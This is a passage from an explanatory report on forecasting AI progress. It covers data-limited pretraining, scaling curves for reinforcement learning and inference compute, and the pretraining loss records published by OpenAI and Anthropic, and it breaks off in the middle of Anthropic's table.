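Developers can also use a model to rewrite the text they have. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again started from 200 million tokens and had an existing model rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. The loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, and then levelled off. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadocument" raised the multiplier to 1.64. Inserting generated explanations between pieces of the original document raised it to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off.

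The rewriting model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge it already had. The team gives reasons to think this is not the whole explanation, including earlier work in which models improved after training on text they had written themselves. Still, a frontier developer whose model has already been trained on nearly all available text could not turn to one trained on much more.

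Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report larger gains. They used reinforcement learning to train small generators that rephrase documents or turn them into other formats, such as questions and answers. They rewarded the generators for good writing, faithfulness to the source and content that the model in training had not yet absorbed. They then trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text that Chinchilla's ratio calls for. With the synthetic text added, that tenth was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as it was with plain repetition. At 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, the synthetic text worked better than an equivalent amount of new human text.

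That last comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. Yu and Xiong measured accuracy on nine benchmarks instead of loss, and they used a separate collection of instruction tasks to choose useful content. Question-and-answer text may improve a model's performance on multiple-choice tests more than its predictions of ordinary text. Yu and Xiong acknowledge that the comparison with new text is not like for like.

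Qin and colleagues, who measured loss and used a fixed generator, found less benefit from paraphrasing. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases beat repetition only for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above 190 million. They extrapolate that paraphrases have no useful effect at 7 billion parameters or more. Yu and Xiong's results suggest that a better generator might change that, but none of these experiments settles the question at large scale.

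Other human text can be a substitute too. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could help as much as doubling the text, even for tasks in natural language. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 2,000 experiments that mixed a scarce kind of text, such as German or mathematics, with plentiful general text. Models could usefully repeat the scarce text 15 to 20 times, because the fresh general text kept them from overfitting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports that mixing general text into the later part of training helped as much as having up to 2.06 times as much scarce specialist text.

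These results are relevant to shortages of particular kinds of text, which are probably the more common problem. They also show that selecting data too strictly raises the loss. When Sedova and colleagues trained on only the best 1% of a web collection alongside general text, the lowest loss they could reach after 30 billion training tokens was 2.80. With the best 10%, it was 2.33, because the model had to repeat each document less often.

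### Diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. Each pass over the data hides different tokens, so the model has something new to predict even when the text is repeated.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on up to 100 million unique tokens. The best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, with no sign of overfitting. They estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive models. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as new text for up to 100 passes.

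But their ordinary models used the standard weight decay of 0.1. With that setting, Xu and colleagues reproduced diffusion's advantage in models of 257 million parameters, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the loss, so the two are about equal. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a badly tuned ordinary model. Hiding tokens did help a little when Xu and colleagues added it to well-tuned ordinary training, as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

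Diffusion would be unattractive for frontier pretraining even if the original comparison were fair. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute at which diffusion overtakes ordinary models grows as the number of unique training tokens to the power 2.174. Their formula gives about 5 × 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens, but nearly 10^31 for 15 trillion. The latter is about 17,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Extrapolating from 100 million tokens to 15 trillion could easily introduce a large error, but probably not one large enough to close that gap.

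### How much past progress came from better text

The experiments described so far hold the text fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much developers had gained by improving the text. They took a published model recipe (including the network's design and training settings) and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

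At 10^19 operations, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text improved scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have. Switching from the old recipe to the new one matched a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were largely independent, since summing a separate effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Over six years, this averages about 1.5-fold a year from better text and 1.24-fold from better recipes, or 1.9-fold together. If text stopped improving while recipes kept improving at the same rate, efficiency would grow only 1.24-fold a year. A forecaster who extends the combined trend is therefore relying mostly on text continuing to improve.

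Those improvements probably came more from the quality of the data than from its quantity. A run of 10^19 operations at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters needs about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit had about 9 billion. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select the most useful pages.

Patel and Han give several reasons why the split may differ at large scale. Many advances in model design made large runs possible, by keeping training stable or reducing memory use, but did not save compute in small runs. Small models also have little capacity to spare, so poor text harms them more than it harms large models. And strict filtering leaves less text, which a frontier developer would have to repeat dozens of times. The need to repeat text is greater because developers train some models on up to 100 times as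 much text as Chinchilla's ratio suggests, to make them cheaper to use.

They did not test synthetic text. They expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic text adds little, but say they have no particular reason to believe this will happen. They also cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find better text by trial and error, since much of the past improvement came from experiments that are easy to run and score.

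### From these experiments to the frontier

The experiments are tiny compared with the models that forecasters care about. Muennighoff's largest run used 9.3 × 10^21 operations, about a 54,000th of the estimate for Grok 4. The largest run in Lovelace's tests of recommended configurations used 3 × 10^19, a 17-millionth of the Grok 4 estimate, and Patel and Han's limit is a 50-millionth of it. Much of the work on data efficiency relies on 200 million tokens of text, and 15 trillion tokens is 75,000 times as many.

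These experiments still give a forecaster some confidence that a curve fitted when text was plentiful gives the wrong loss when text is short and can point to the wrong model size. They give similar confidence that the lowest loss achievable with limited text depends partly on the training recipe, so it would be a mistake to treat today's limit as permanent, as Hubbert did with oil. Kim and colleagues lowered their estimate of the best achievable loss from 3.75 to 3.17 without adding any text.

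If developers increase parameters and text in equal proportion, text has to grow as the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. The full 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency would cover roughly two years of that growth, provided it carried over to the frontier and developers had enough compute for the extra training. Keeping pace for a decade would require a combined gain of about 3,000-fold from new text and better use of it, far more than these experiments have achieved.

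## Experiments that scale reinforcement learning and inference compute

A developer who runs short of new text can put more compute into reinforcement learning or let the finished model reason for longer. Both options have their own scaling curves, which plot the share of tasks a model gets right rather than its loss. That share cannot exceed 100%, while pretraining loss can keep falling towards its floor over many orders of magnitude of compute. A success rate that gains 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute goes from 20% to 80% after four increases and then has little room left, so anyone who extends the curve has to decide where it will level off.

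The curve's shape also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. A model may be near the top of the curve for school mathematics but near the bottom for research mathematics. A curve can therefore flatten because the test has become too easy, even while the model keeps improving at harder work.

### A sigmoid with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on RL for language models, mostly on mathematics problems. They described the success rate R after an amount of RL compute C as

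R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The curve is S-shaped (a sigmoid) when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

The equation rearranges to

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

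so the ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come is a power law in compute. With the team's standard recipe B was 1.92, and doubling compute multiplied that ratio by 3.8. Late in training, the distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^−B, much as reducible loss shrinks towards its floor.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 problems, 1,000 of which the team held back for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the average success rate gave one point on the curve. More compute meant more passes over the same training problems, so the ceiling is specific to this model and this set of problems.

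Khatri and colleagues excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly the first pass over the problems, from their fits. In that phase, success rises fast and less stable recipes often behave erratically. For the largest run, fits that started at zero, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours all gave a ceiling of 64.5%, so the exclusion hardly mattered.

They fitted that run's curve to its first 50,000 GPU-hours and then let training continue to 100,000. The later success rates followed the extrapolation closely. A larger model's success rates also followed its extrapolation closely, with the curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked up to 45,000. A power law with a ceiling, the usual form for pretraining, did much worse on the largest run. It put the ceiling at 100% or 74%, depending on where the fit began, while the actual curve levelled off near 65%.

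These tests were easier than they look. According to the fitted constants, the model in the largest run had already made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours. The second 50,000 added about 5% of the gain, at most three points of success rate, so a forecast of no further change would have been nearly right. The larger model had made 90% of its gain when the forecast began. Unlike the power law, the sigmoid found the right level for the plateau, but the team tested it mainly on the flat part of the curve.

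Some recipes became unstable before reaching a plateau. The team's baseline did so after about 3,500 GPU-hours and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's after 6,000, as too many of the models' answers hit the length limit. The equation has no term for this instability. The ceiling also varied with the recipe and the size of the model. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and the larger model's ceiling was 71%. Like the floor that Kim and colleagues lowered for data-limited pretraining, a fitted ceiling applies to a particular recipe and model, and is a poor guide to what RL can achieve in general.

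### Two ceilings from the same early points

A forecaster usually wants to know the ceiling long before training reaches it. The curve for the largest run has a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,900 GPU-hours, a steepness of 1.70 and an assumed starting point of 30%. An alternative curve, for comparison, has a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 15,600 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.59.

| GPU-hours | Success rate, ceiling 64.5% | Success rate, ceiling 80% |
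|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 4,000 | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| 6,000 | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 52.7% | 55.5% |
| 50,000 | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| 100,000 | 63.7% | 77.5% |

Up to 8,000 GPU-hours, the two curves differ by at most about 0.2 points. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the standard error of a single measurement can be as large as 0.4 points, so these early results would barely distinguish the two curves. Even a successful forecast to 16,000 GPU-hours would be weak evidence about the ceiling, because the curves are still less than three points apart there, compared with 14 points at 100,000 GPU-hours.

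Khatri and colleagues compared three runs of the same recipe and estimated the uncertainty of their ceilings at two points. But they fitted those runs up to about three times the midpoint, so the margin doesn't apply to a fit that stops before the midpoint.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve chess puzzles. Most of their RL runs ended well before saturation, so they gave up on estimating a ceiling and fitted a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points to the success rate. This log-linear law approximates the middle of a sigmoid. It is easier to fit because it has fewer constants, but it predicts a success rate above 100% if extended far enough.

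### Sigmoid or straight line

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws directly. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute.

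Within the fitted range, the laws were often almost indistinguishable, and each had an average R² (the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for) above 0.99. That figure is presumably for scores averaged over several benchmarks, since R² for single benchmarks ranges from about 0.85 to 0.99.

Beyond step 200, the forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were unreliable. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model also trained on code levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better. Which law predicted better therefore depended on the training problems, and a forecaster at step 200 could not have known which to use. Khatri and colleagues tested on held-out problems of the same kind as the training set, which is probably one reason their forecasts look more dependable.

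The fitted ceilings were even less stable than the forecasts. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the fit for the mathematics-only model gave a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours. For the model that also trained on code, the ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. That model had already scored 36.7% at step 200, so it had about 12 points left to gain under the first fit and about one under the second.

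Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws from a theory in which RL shifts a model's preferences among strategies it already has. In the derivation, each law is an approximation over a limited range of compute, and its error grows as that range widens. This is a reason to trust either law near the compute levels already measured, but it doesn't help in choosing between them far from those levels.

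### Agents that learn during a task

Reinforcement learning uses compute to change a model's parameters. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, instead tests agents whose parameters stay fixed while they work on a task for 12 hours or more, keeping code, notes and feedback as they go. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, software engineering and formal proofs. Its curves plot the average score against time spent working, so they show how much scores improve with more inference compute.

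For all five models tested, a sigmoid in the logarithm of time fitted the average score very closely, with a mean R² of 0.998. The ByteDance team explains the shape with a simple model. Let x be the share of the attainable score that an agent has unlocked. Each part it has solved helps with related parts, so progress is proportional to x. It is also proportional to 1 − x, the share still available. If search gets harder at such a rate that progress depends on the logarithm of time, then

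dx / d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x)

and the solution is a sigmoid. The team expects this to fail where tasks have strong bottlenecks or where different tasks progress at very different speeds.

The R² of 0.998 is partly a result of how the scores are calculated. The score at any time is the agent's best so far, so it can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out long plateaus and sudden jumps in the individual records. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points against 0.39 for the sigmoid and 0.72 for a straight line. The data therefore favour a curve that levels off, but give little basis for choosing which one.

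The forecasting test is more informative. The team fitted the sigmoid to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12-hour run with a typical error below one point for every model. But average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so there was little change to predict. Sigmoids also fitted runs of 28 and 72 hours on fewer tasks, but the team fitted those curves to all the data and made no forecasts from them.

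Agents gained more from continuous experience than from repeated fresh attempts. On 17 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run, against 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs. Newer models also learned much faster. On 18 tasks, the gain in the first two hours was about eight times as large for a model released in April 2026 as for one released in September 2025, so even an accurate curve for one model can go out of date within months.

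### The o1 charts and longer reasoning

The best-known curves for inference compute date from September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. One chart plotted accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against RL compute, and another plotted it against inference compute. In both, accuracy rose along a nearly straight line, with compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each axis covered about a hundredfold range.

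More recent work is less encouraging about letting models think for longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measures what each additional stretch of reasoning adds and identifies "overthinking", where longer reasoning is associated with models abandoning correct answers. An 8,000-token response costs 16 times as much to generate as a 500-token one, so a developer can pay more for a worse result.

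Another way to use inference compute is to make many separate attempts at each question. Before any RL, the model that Cheng and colleagues studied solved 16% of the 2024 AIME questions with one attempt each. It solved 51% at least once in 16 attempts and 90% at least once in 1,024. Someone who can't tell which answers are correct will gain less from the extra attempts.

### Does RL scale at half the rate?

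Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared the slopes in the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In a later OpenAI chart that included the next model, o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased ten-thousandfold. Both RL results work out to about 16 points for each tenfold increase in compute, roughly half the slope for inference.

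Because the RL curve has half the slope of the inference curve on a logarithmic axis, getting the same improvement from RL requires squaring the compute multiple. Matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute therefore takes a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute. Using a rough conversion between inference and pretraining, Ord estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, about the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. RL was still an efficient way to improve models at first because developers had used so little compute on it. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much compute.

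Cheng and colleagues' results provide a check using a different model. The table converts these results to points gained per tenfold increase in compute. For the model before RL, it uses the range from 1 to 16 attempts.

| Benchmark | More attempts | RL on mathematics | RL on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13 | 22 |
| AIME 2025 | 18 | 9 | 11 |
| MATH500 | 15 | 6 | 7 |

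RL's slope is about 0.4 to 0.7 times the slope for extra attempts, so Ord's "half" is a fair summary for mathematics. The comparison overstates the benefit of inference because it assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt.

But the fraction is not always half in RL. Adding 5,000 coding problems raised the slope on AIME 2024 from 13 points to 22. Shen and colleagues found that the slope also depends on pretraining. They pretrained chess models with up to a billion parameters on different amounts of human play, then applied RL. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same pattern.

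If better pretraining makes RL more productive, a shortage of text that halts pretraining progress would also hold back RL, even though RL looks like a substitute for pretraining. A forecaster who takes the RL slope from years when pretraining was still improving may therefore overestimate future gains. The chess models are very small, so the size of this effect at the frontier is unknown.

Ord compares how much a given increase in each kind of compute improves performance. How much frontier progress came from inference spending is a separate question, because it depends on how far developers moved along each curve.

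### How much RL learns from each token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord offers an explanation for RL's poor returns. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes about 16 bits of information, but a trained model can predict most of that, which leaves about 3 bits to learn. In RL on tasks with a right or wrong result, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result provides at most one bit. For agents working on long software tasks, Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess. On these figures, RL supplies between 30,000 and 3 million times less information per token than pretraining.

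He calls these upper limits on what a model could learn. Developers can supply more information by giving partial credit. One bit about success at a valuable task may also be more useful than many bits about the wording of a careless web comment.

Even if the ratio is right, it does not explain the slope. Suppose that RL needs k times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, at every scale. In a log-linear law with slope b, the success rate becomes

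R = a + b × log(C / k) = (a − b × log k) + b × log C

The factor k lowers the whole line without changing its slope, b. In a sigmoid, it multiplies the midpoint by k without changing the steepness. RL can have a lower slope only if it becomes less efficient as training proceeds. Ord has accepted that his information argument has the wrong form to explain the slope by itself.

One of Khatri and colleagues' experiments comes close to a direct test of the reply to Ord. They raised the limit on response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the model could write much more before receiving each reward. The curve's midpoint moved from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, a factor of 4.4. Its steepness hardly changed, from 1.92 to 1.89, and its ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%. Longer attempts delayed progress without flattening the curve, as the reply predicts.

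RL can also become less efficient within a run, because models tend to write longer answers as training continues. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows as the square of the steps, and a tenfold increase in compute yields half as much progress as a tenfold increase in steps. Cheng and colleagues found slopes 22 to 31% lower when measured by GPU-hours than by steps, which they attribute to longer answers. On AIME 2024, the mathematics-only model gained 18 points per tenfold increase in steps and 13 per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. The slope for inference was 30, so longer answers explain part of the gap between RL and inference, but well under half of it.

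Each attempt also yields less information as a model masters its training problems. An attempt with an even chance of success yields one bit, one with a 90% chance yields 0.47 and one with a 99% chance yields only 0.08. Developers can slow this decline by supplying harder problems. When Khatri and colleagues stopped training on problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time, its performance ceiling rose. Part of RL's apparent limit may therefore be a shortage of suitable tasks, which developers can relieve more easily than a shortage of human text.

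Ord guesses that scarce information will reduce models' breadth more than their skill at the tasks they train on. The evidence is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics raised one model's score on a planning test from 54% to 66% but lowered its score on using software tools from 31% to 23%. A different model trained on the same problems got worse at planning and better at using tools. So a scaling curve for mathematics is a poor basis for forecasting other abilities, even when it predicts mathematics well.

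### How far the curves have predicted

The longest extrapolation of an RL curve comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two games and rated them with Elo scores, the measure of relative strength used in chess. They fitted a straight line to results from runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations, then tested it with up to a hundred times more compute.

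At ten times the compute, the forecast was slightly too high in one game and slightly too low in the other, with each error equivalent to about six percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times the compute, it was about 80 Elo points too high in both games, which means an agent as strong as forecast would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time. The actual gain was 17 to 18% smaller than predicted. Forecasts based on the games' own scores were far less accurate. It probably helps that Elo has no ceiling, but it only compares agents with one another and can't be converted into a share of tasks completed.

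| Curve | Furthest test beyond the fitted data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RL on mathematics, sigmoid (Khatri and colleagues) | 2.8 times the compute | Close, mostly on the plateau |
| RL, both laws (Cheng and colleagues) | Nearly 2 times the compute | Good in mathematics, unreliable in coding and planning |
| Learning during a task, sigmoid (*EdgeBench*) | 1.8 times the time | Typical error below one point |
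| RL in games, Elo (Zheng and colleagues) | 100 times the compute | Gain overestimated by about a fifth |
| Accuracy against inference compute (o1 chart) | None | OpenAI published no forecast |

For language models, the tests extrapolate less than threefold beyond the fitted data. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, so one generation of frontier models can exceed the whole tested range. The curve deserves most of the weight in a forecast that extrapolates by up to a factor of two, if the recipe is stable and the tasks are the kind it trains on. A forecast for a tenfold increase depends heavily on whether the forecaster chose a straight line or a sigmoid, and on a ceiling that early data may not reveal.

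## The pretraining loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Small experiments can't show whether the loss of frontier models has kept falling. Developers know their own figures but rarely publish them. OpenAI released its record on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic released its own on 4 December, both as part of a policy debate. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

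### OpenAI's series

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models after pretraining and before any RL. It tested them all on the same sample of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

The table gives the values for eight of the models. Those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts each loss L into e^−L, the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token.

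| Model | Year | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | 2026, unreleased | 0.732 | 48% |

Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.008 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years later. It stayed nearly flat through GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to the next model, GPT-5.3.

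GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is the exception, which Mowshowitz attributes to its size. The model shows that OpenAI could already reach a clearly lower loss. But larger models cost more to run, and two months later the company released o3, whose loss was back at 0.902. The series therefore reflects which models OpenAI chose to release as well as how good its pretraining was. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the later improvement only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

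### A break in February 2026

In an analysis for METR published two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight segments to the record by release date, leaving out the internal model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

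At least seven of the 13 models came out before 2026, so the steep segment is based on at most six points over nine months. The slope of the earlier segment also averages a large step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the almost three years of little change that followed. A forecaster who started the line at GPT-4 would find a nearly flat trend before 2026 and a much larger acceleration.

The acceleration almost disappears when OpenAI's best results are compared over longer periods. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.114 in 27 months, or 0.051 a year. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it fell by 0.115 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year, which is about 30% faster. This calculation averages a long pause with the burst that followed, so it understates the pace of 2026. It may still be the better guide to how much OpenAI's pretraining can improve over several years.

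Using release dates can also distort how fast loss appears to fall. If a company finishes two models six months apart but gets the second ready for release three months faster, the releases are only three months apart, and the decline in loss looks twice as steep as it was.

### Why scaling laws suggest a slowdown

If loss follows a power law with a floor and compute grows by a constant factor each year, reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each year. If it starts at 0.40 and falls by 20% a year, the first three annual drops are 0.080, 0.064 and 0.051. A chart of loss by date should therefore flatten gradually, and sooner if text runs short, so a decline that becomes several times steeper needs an explanation.

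Pretraining loss could fall unusually fast because compute grew much faster than before, because better methods or data made each unit of compute more effective, or because the scaling curve itself became steeper. The first two are hard to tell apart from outside the labs, so forecasters often combine them into effective compute, the amount of compute that would have given the same result with the old methods.

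The effective compute required to go from o3's loss of 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 depends on the loss floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company can estimate well. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, reducible loss falls by 34% for each tenfold increase in compute when parameters and text grow together. If that rate applied to OpenAI's code, the drop would take about 4.5 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.3, 11 times with a floor of 0.5 and 34 times with a floor of 0.6. The floor must be below 0.68 if Pachocki is right to expect future models to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. These multiples are only illustrative, since the constants come from much smaller models trained on other text, but none is implausible for a company that had gone two years without improving its pretraining much.

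### Two years of work arriving at once

The forum commenter gw offers the simplest explanation, a backlog of research and unused compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in the METR chart. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining followed within five or six months. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for a few overlapping increases in scale.

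A backlog of this size could account for the whole drop as a delayed move along the old scaling curve, with no need for a new one. If OpenAI's compute spending grew threefold a year and efficiency improved 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small runs, effective compute would grow about 32-fold in two years. That would be nearly enough to produce the drop even with a loss floor of 0.6.

gw doesn't present this as certain, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults the METR report for leaving it out. That criticism is fair. The timing fits, and the explanation also accounts for the flat years, which an explanation based only on new discoveries in 2026 does not. The evidence for it is still partly a company executive's description of his own product. GPT-4.5 also complicates the story, because OpenAI did manage at least one larger pretraining run during the supposed two-year failure.

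The steep decline should therefore not last. Once a company has applied its backlog, it can improve only as fast as it finds new methods and obtains new compute. OpenAI's loss would then keep falling, but at a rate closer to the long-run average than to 0.156 a year.

### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts that it is right but accepts that it could be.

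Sampling noise from the small test set is an unlikely cause. If the set held 100,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average would be about 0.006. The true error would be larger because neighbouring tokens are related, but all the models were tested on the same text, so much of the error would cancel in a comparison. Noise of this size could hide a small improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it couldn't produce a drop of 0.14.

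The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its switch from the tokenizer used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the one used for GPT-4o, which has about twice the vocabulary. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to split the same code into fewer, longer tokens. Each token then contains more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the code as a whole just as well.

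If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 under the old one. Pretraining would then have improved considerably between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but most of the improvement would not show in the published figures. Part of the flat stretch could therefore be an artefact. But that tokenizer change cannot explain why loss stayed flat after GPT-4o. To account for the whole fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a later tokenizer would have had to split the same code into 19% more tokens, whereas the earlier change probably reduced the number. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the loss per character, which doesn't depend on how the tokenizer divides the text.

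Kaplan also lists several training choices that can raise measured loss without making the model worse after RL, 机器之心 reports. A developer can change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) near the end of training, add training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. If OpenAI had reversed choices like these in early 2026, loss would have fallen without a matching improvement in what the models could learn.

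This flexibility would matter more if developers adopted loss limits. A company near a limit could make its measured loss look worse at little commercial cost, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan contrasts this with benchmark indexes, where a developer would have to weaken its product or lie to get a lower score. Loss published before any limit exists is therefore probably better evidence for forecasters than loss published afterwards.

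### More code, better data and help from AI

The test set contains only code, so a model can improve on it by training on more or better code. Its loss on ordinary prose might fall much less, or rise if code took the place of other text. Raschka expects some further pretraining gains from "fairly boring work", such as setting the share of code in the training mix. Developers also had a commercial reason to favour code as they turned towards programming agents.

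This could make OpenAI's record an accurate measure of code prediction but a poor measure of pretraining as a whole. A second series on held-out prose would help to distinguish general progress from progress on code. Similar drops on both would point to more compute or generally better methods, whereas a drop only on code would point to the training mix. Better data in general is also a plausible cause, since Patel and Han found that better text had saved more compute than better recipes.

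AI systems may also have sped up the research. Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to consist of more efficient use of compute. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, so he presumably doesn't regard the decline of 2026 as that avalanche.

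Help from AI and a research backlog could both have contributed to the fall in loss, since AI agents could have run many of the experiments that let OpenAI finish its delayed work. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a backlog runs out, while AI help with research should grow as the models improve. If loss kept falling as steeply through 2027, the fall would be hard to attribute to research held up in 2024 and 2025.

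### Anthropic's series

Anthropic's record starts with its first Claude model and comes from its own code. 机器之心 gives these values and dates the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 to September 2026, but Epoch AI dates it to 9 November.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
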